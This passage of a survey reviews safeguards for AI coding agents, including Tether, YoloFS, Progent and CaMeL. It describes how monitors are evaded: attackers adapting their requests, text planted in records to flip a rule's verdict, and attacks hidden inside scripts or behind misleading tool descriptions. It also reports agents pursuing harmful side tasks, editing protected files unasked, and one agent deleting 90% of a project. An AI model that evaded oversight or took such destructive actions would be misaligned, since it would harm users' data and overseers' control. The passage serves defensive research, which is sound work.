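False positive rates per call can't be meaningfully ranked against rates per run. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes another monitor, counts a harmless run as a false positive if the monitor intervenes at any step. If a monitor wrongly flags 1.73% of calls and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in 29.5% of harmless runs with 20 calls (1 − 0.9827²⁰). That is almost the same as the 29.3% in the table, but it doesn't show that the two monitors are equally good, because the tasks and the harmful cases also differ.

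Recall has similar problems. It can measure recognition of one command in 3,181 conversations or detection of hundreds of different chains, and it may not account for when the monitor raised a flag. In the tests with split requests, the monitor that read everything and judged the agent's actions had a recall of 94.3%, but its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm in only 43.3% of harmful runs. Most of the other flags came earlier, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may prevent the harm, but it may also stop work that was still harmless.

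Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every monitor is tested on the same cases, but their ranking can change between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a model for screening conversations, beat StepGuard on harmful requests by 82.2% to 73.8%, but missed most of the unsafe calls in the prompt injection benchmark. Developers choosing a monitor would learn more by testing the candidates on records of their own agents' calls.

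### Opponents who adapt

A monitor that catches 90% of test attacks but always misses one version has zero recall against an attacker who finds and reuses that version.

In the STAC experiments, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call before making it. This reduced successful attacks from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first attempt, but the attacking model then adapted its requests to the agent's replies, and two turns later 86.7% of attacks had succeeded. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks worked somewhat better, with 78.1% of attacks succeeding. Both defenses were instructions to the agent, but a separate monitor that reads the same conversation could face the same kind of pressure.

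Adapting to a defense can also weaken an attack. When the researchers showed the attacking model the exact text of a defense, its success rate fell by 7 to 10 points because it replaced its natural-looking requests with more obvious attempts to get around the instructions. Testing with an attacker that adapts poorly can therefore make a defense look better than it is.

Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker who could plant text in the record could make an unknown account look familiar to their rule about known accounts. This reversed the rule's verdict in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent itself had made, which stopped all the planted text they tried. Both versions of the rule caught the same attacks and raised the same number of false alarms on the original recordings, so a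 test on those recordings alone would not have shown that the second version was safer.

StepGuard's developers did not test it against adaptive attackers, and Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark is not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary. Because an attacker can always reuse the attacks in a test, a monitor's score is an upper limit on how well it would do against someone free to choose the attack. A bad score is therefore still evidence that the monitor would do badly against such an attacker.

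## Trials of systems that check effects

A harness can run a command somewhere harmless and look at the result instead of predicting what the command will do. In November 2026, Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities published Tether, which does this for shell commands. It is an attempt at Anderson's reference monitor for agents that work in a terminal, and it evaluates a command by its effects on files, the network and user privileges, not by its text.

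### How Tether runs a command

Tether handles every command in the same way:

1. It places a disposable layer over the disk. The command can read the usual files, but everything it writes goes into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls and holds its outgoing network requests in a proxy, a program that all the traffic has to pass through.
3. It translates these records into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
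4. It checks the actions against a policy and updates the sensitivity labels that it keeps for files.
5. If the policy allows all the actions, it commits the layer, which means applying the changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company's inventory, servers.csv, which has the label Sensitive. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. In simplified form, the rule is:

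```
on upload(file, destination):
    allow if label(file) is Public, otherwise deny
```

The agent then proposes three commands.

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that reads only the current command has to treat them alike. A monitor that also reads earlier commands could detect the copy here, but probably not if a script had made it.

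Write σ(f) for the label of file f, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside a label that the destination folder may add, copying file s over file d gives

σ′(d) = σ(s).

The inventory's label therefore follows its contents through any number of temporary files. If the agent later copied a public template over the report, the report would become Public again. Tether also keeps a label T for what the agent itself has read:

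reading f: T′ = T ⊔ σ(f)

writing f: σ′(f) = σ(f) ⊔ T

The copy command doesn't show the inventory to the agent, so T stays the same. If the agent had displayed the inventory and then written the report in its own words, T would have made the report Sensitive, whatever it contained.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that checks a log of past events. A Dogwood rule can detect a copy of the inventory followed by an upload, but each additional intermediate copy needs another rule. A single rule broad enough to cover any number of copies would also block uploads of harmless files that the agent wrote after reading the inventory.

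Tether's labels can be imprecise because system calls don't show which bytes a process moved. So whenever a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy. If the process has read several files, Tether records that it combined them all. A script that opens the inventory to count the servers and then saves today's date to a log would make the log Sensitive. This causes some false alarms but makes Tether less likely to miss a real transfer.

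### What the proofs guarantee

Tether's policy language is built into Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved several general properties of the policy engine. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, and reordering the rules makes no difference. A denied action also leaves all labels unchanged.

They then proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, including that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights once it has read Sensitive or untrusted data. These proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, which testing can't do.

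But the proofs are about abstract actions, which Tether has to infer from system calls. If it missed some way of copying a file, the report would stay Public and Tether would allow the second upload, even though every theorem would still be true. The researchers tested this inference by generating chains of file operations with known labels, carrying out each operation with a randomly chosen mechanism, and comparing Tether's labels with the known ones. Such tests can find errors but can't show that none are left. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing program and the proxy.

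The labels themselves have to be right too. If nobody had labeled the inventory Sensitive, Tether would have allowed all three commands.

### Tether and Auto Mode on the same runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in 10 simulated production environments. In some recordings the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task.

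The researchers excluded recordings they couldn't replay to the end or whose outside services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and model it. That left 344 runs with an attack and 1,590 harmless ones.

They replayed the same runs with an open-source implementation of Auto Mode, the Claude Code classifier that has replaced most approval prompts. The implementation used Claude Sonnet 5, and they tested it with its default rules and again with Tether's policy and resource lists added to its instructions. Each cell below gives recall and then the false-positive rate per run.

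| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% / 35.3% | 97.9% / 5.7% | 91.6% / 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with the written policy | 82.4% / 14.7% | 98.6% / 1.7% | 89.2% / 3.5% |

Tether's perfect recall is largely due to how the researchers selected the attacks. They excluded attacks that break no rule about files, privileges or the network, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. The result shows that the translation and the policy work together on realistic attacks of the kind they were designed for, but it doesn't show how many attacks Tether would stop in ordinary use.

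The comparison has the same bias, because it leaves out the attacks where a monitor that understands code would have the advantage. Even so, the results differed between the two benchmarks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was clearly better on both measures. On LinuxArena, some operators would prefer Auto Mode with the written policy, which missed only 2 of 145 attacks and flagged 23 harmless runs, while Tether flagged 69.

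Auto Mode's false alarms were mostly blocked file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. Giving it the policy reduced these errors, but it was inconsistent about network destinations outside the approved list. With either set of instructions, it missed attacks inside scripts whose behavior wasn't apparent from the command line. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts.

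In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected system file although the task hadn't asked for it, for instance while installing a package. In another 7, it contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead.

The other 17 came from reading sensitive files, often through broad searches. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file it can, including secret ones. Tether can't detect whether the agent used anything from those files, so it treats them as read and blocks later actions. Even a perfect policy wouldn't fix this as long as system calls are the only evidence.

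The false-positive rate may be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy with a language model's help until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs from the benchmarks, and they describe no separate set of runs for the final test. They set the file labels and the approved hosts from the task descriptions, without using information about the side tasks. The replays also can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a false alarm by doing the job another way.

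Of the remaining replayable cases, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgment about content. Rules about data flow can't determine whether a new line of code in a permitted file is a bug fix or sabotage. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model for such cases, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

A stricter policy that stops background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%. But Tether doesn't model what happens inside those operations, so it can only block them or prompt the user. That would be of little use for an agent whose job is to query a database.

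### Sandboxes and file systems with an undo

A conventional sandbox sets a boundary in advance and doesn't examine what happens inside it. Zhong and colleagues found that this boundary was a poor fit in 41 of their 290 reports of misused files. Sandboxes blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors, all of which agents legitimately needed. But they let agents delete files in the project folder or leak credentials that were inside the boundary.

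When a command fails in a sandbox, many harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. After enough of these prompts, some users turn the sandbox off. Of the six harnesses in the comparison, Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default with this kind of fallback. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none.

Zhong and colleagues' own system, YoloFS, is a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It lets the agent make changes more freely but keeps them provisional. Like Tether, it puts changes in a separate store, but it usually lets the agent and the user decide whether to keep them. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the result.

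Git, which many programmers already use, isn't a full substitute. It records only the files somebody has chosen to track, and it keeps its history in a folder the agent can delete.

Undo can't protect a secret, such as a password, once an agent has read it. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to open a file the user hasn't made a rule about, and asks the user whether to allow it. The prompt names the file and the operation, and the user's answer can apply to all later commands that use that path. By default, YoloFS asks before a command reads files in the user's home folder outside the project.

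The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. One command, for example, formatted code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 projects, although nobody had told it to look for any.

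In the other three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were normal. For instance, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to reject. But a program played the user in these tests, so they don't show how often a real person would spot the problem.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying a single file, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of times the user had to respond fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex with its sandbox also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage over a good sandbox is more in showing and undoing damage than in reducing prompts. YoloFS added little delay; in a test that involved building the Linux kernel, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit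 more than 100,000 files.

### Rules for typed calls

Tools that are narrower than a shell have separate, typed arguments, which are easier to write rules about. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow send_slack_msg only when the recipient is Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

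Writing such rules for every task would be tedious, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. This is risky, because the agent may learn it from an attacker's email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can determine whether logical conditions are compatible, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If

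A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy permits nothing new, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve the change.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the model proposes adding three tools, which requires approval. After the agent looks up Alice's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name. This change doesn't require approval. Another email then contains a request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

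On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated tasks, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, but the reduction was also large with Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5% on AgentDojo.

To represent a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every new permission automatically. The low attack rates therefore reflect how well the language model wrote the rules, not the solver's guarantee. The first policy alone, which the model wrote before the agent read anything from outside, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each new permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so such review may be practical.

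Most of the remaining attacks on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Such names make a policy based on names and arguments less reliable. Shi, He and colleagues doubt that people could tell the tools apart without knowing which to trust. When the researchers used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the rules stopped all the attacks.

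### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from 2025, tracks whether an argument's value, such as an account number, came from the user or from a stranger's email. Checking the value alone doesn't reveal its source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL uses a privileged language model to plan the task from the user's request and a quarantined one, which can't call tools, to read outside material.

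According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. For an invoice, it might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("invoice from the printer")
account = quarantined_model("Which account?", email)
pay(account, 80)
```

Text in the email can't add a step to this program. It can still supply the wrong account number, but the software that runs the program records that the number came from an email. Before calling `pay`, the software checks whether the policy allows a payment to an account number from that source.

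*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which attaches labels to messages, arguments and results. FIDES treats tools as conservatively as Tether treats processes, giving the result of a call a label at least as strict as the labels on the call and on every stored value the tool may have read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such policies check consequential calls, while calls classed as non-consequential may always run.

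That division requires somebody to know what each tool does. If the developers of a harness classify search_files as non-consequential because its description mentions only reading, its hidden upload goes unchecked. Tracking where data came from mainly defends against prompt injection and protects much less against calls with unexpected effects.

CaMeL works well against prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of performance as modest. The larger drawback is the extra time and computing it needs. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or change the prompt.

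*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured how many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, were used by agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defense. FIDES used 29 times as many input tokens and 143 times as many output tokens. For the same evaluation, the paid models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. The ratios could be quite different for agents that mainly call typed tools.

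### Which mismatches each design addresses

| Design | Argument injection | Ambiguous parameter | Hidden side effect | Check-use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Catches effects that break the policy | Catches effects that break the policy | Catches forbidden file changes and network traffic on the same machine | Judges the changes that it will commit |
| YoloFS | Shows file changes and can undo them | Shows file changes and can undo them | Shows file changes, but not uploads | Lets the user judge the changes before committing them |
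| Progent | Can reject suspicious values | Can require an explicit value | No | No |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Can restrict values from outsiders | No | Only if somebody has declared the effect | No |

A conventional sandbox limits the damage from all four mismatches to whatever is inside its boundary.

Tether doesn't need a list of every program's options, because it checks what the program did. But if a search program treats the file name "-old" as options and only searches in the wrong way, no forbidden effect occurs, so Tether doesn't block the wrong answer. Marking where the options end is still the better remedy for that error.

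None of these designs can determine whether a user who typed 03/04/2026 meant March or April. YoloFS comes closest, because a user who reviews the changes may notice that files from the wrong month are gone.

Staging also creates a delay between running a command and committing its changes. If a colleague edits the same file in the meantime, the commit may overwrite the edit. YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other systems. A conditional write is more suitable for protecting data in a shared database.

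Whether Tether can observe a hidden side effect depends on where the tool's code runs. If search_files runs under Tether on the user's computer, Tether can observe its upload. If it runs on somebody else's server, the user's computer sends one ordinary request, and Tether cannot observe what the server does with the query afterwards. In that case, the user can only limit what the server receives.

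### Effects that nobody can take back

A staged file is easy to discard because the harness controls the disk. It doesn't control a bank or a recipient's mailbox. *Cordon* (2026), which describes transactions for agents, states the difference as a condition for committing a transaction T:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

C stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy, E for the external effects, and W and D for local state that the system can restore. The system can cancel pending external effects until the commit, after which it can only keep a record or try to compensate, for example by requesting a refund.

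*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects more finely. It delays effects that can wait, lets reversible ones happen and reverses them if the task fails, and blocks irreversible ones until the commit. This protection works only for irreversible actions that somebody has classified correctly. If a tool looks read-only but also sends an email, the system would not block it, so a misleading description can also defeat this safeguard.

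As with edit automata, holding an effect back fails when the agent needs the reply, such as a hotel's confirmation number. Tether therefore decides whether to allow each network request when the command makes it, based on the actions so far. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the command's file changes, but it can't undo requests that have already gone out.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Recovery often fails even on a user's own computer. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, the user couldn't fully recover data or a disclosure couldn't be reversed.

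### Wrong policies and lost convenience

All of these systems enforce someone's judgment of what an agent should be allowed to do. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Formal checks help find contradictions and loopholes in a policy, but they compare it with properties that people also wrote. A policy can satisfy all seven of Tether's proven properties and still allow the wrong host for a particular task.

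*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version of Progent because hand-written rules invite errors and automatic updates depended on the model to recognize malicious instructions. The solver now prevents the model from adding permissions without approval. It can't correct the model's first policy if that was too broad, or help a user who approves a bad request, and Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

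Strict policies also make agents less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defenses. Of these, 33 required extra computation, and most couldn't handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Acting on Alice's email is such a task, because a plan completed before the agent opens the email can't include the steps it requests. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that tracking information flow slows agents substantially, and calls for lighter methods and safe ways to relax labels.

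Tether's tracing program noticeably slowed the experiments, and the prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation services in its tests. Sistla and colleagues expect faster tracing methods to help with the slowdown and a different kind of proxy to help with the limited decryption.

People tend to switch off safeguards they find too inconvenient. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user disabled the protection against deleting files so the agent could clean up some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.
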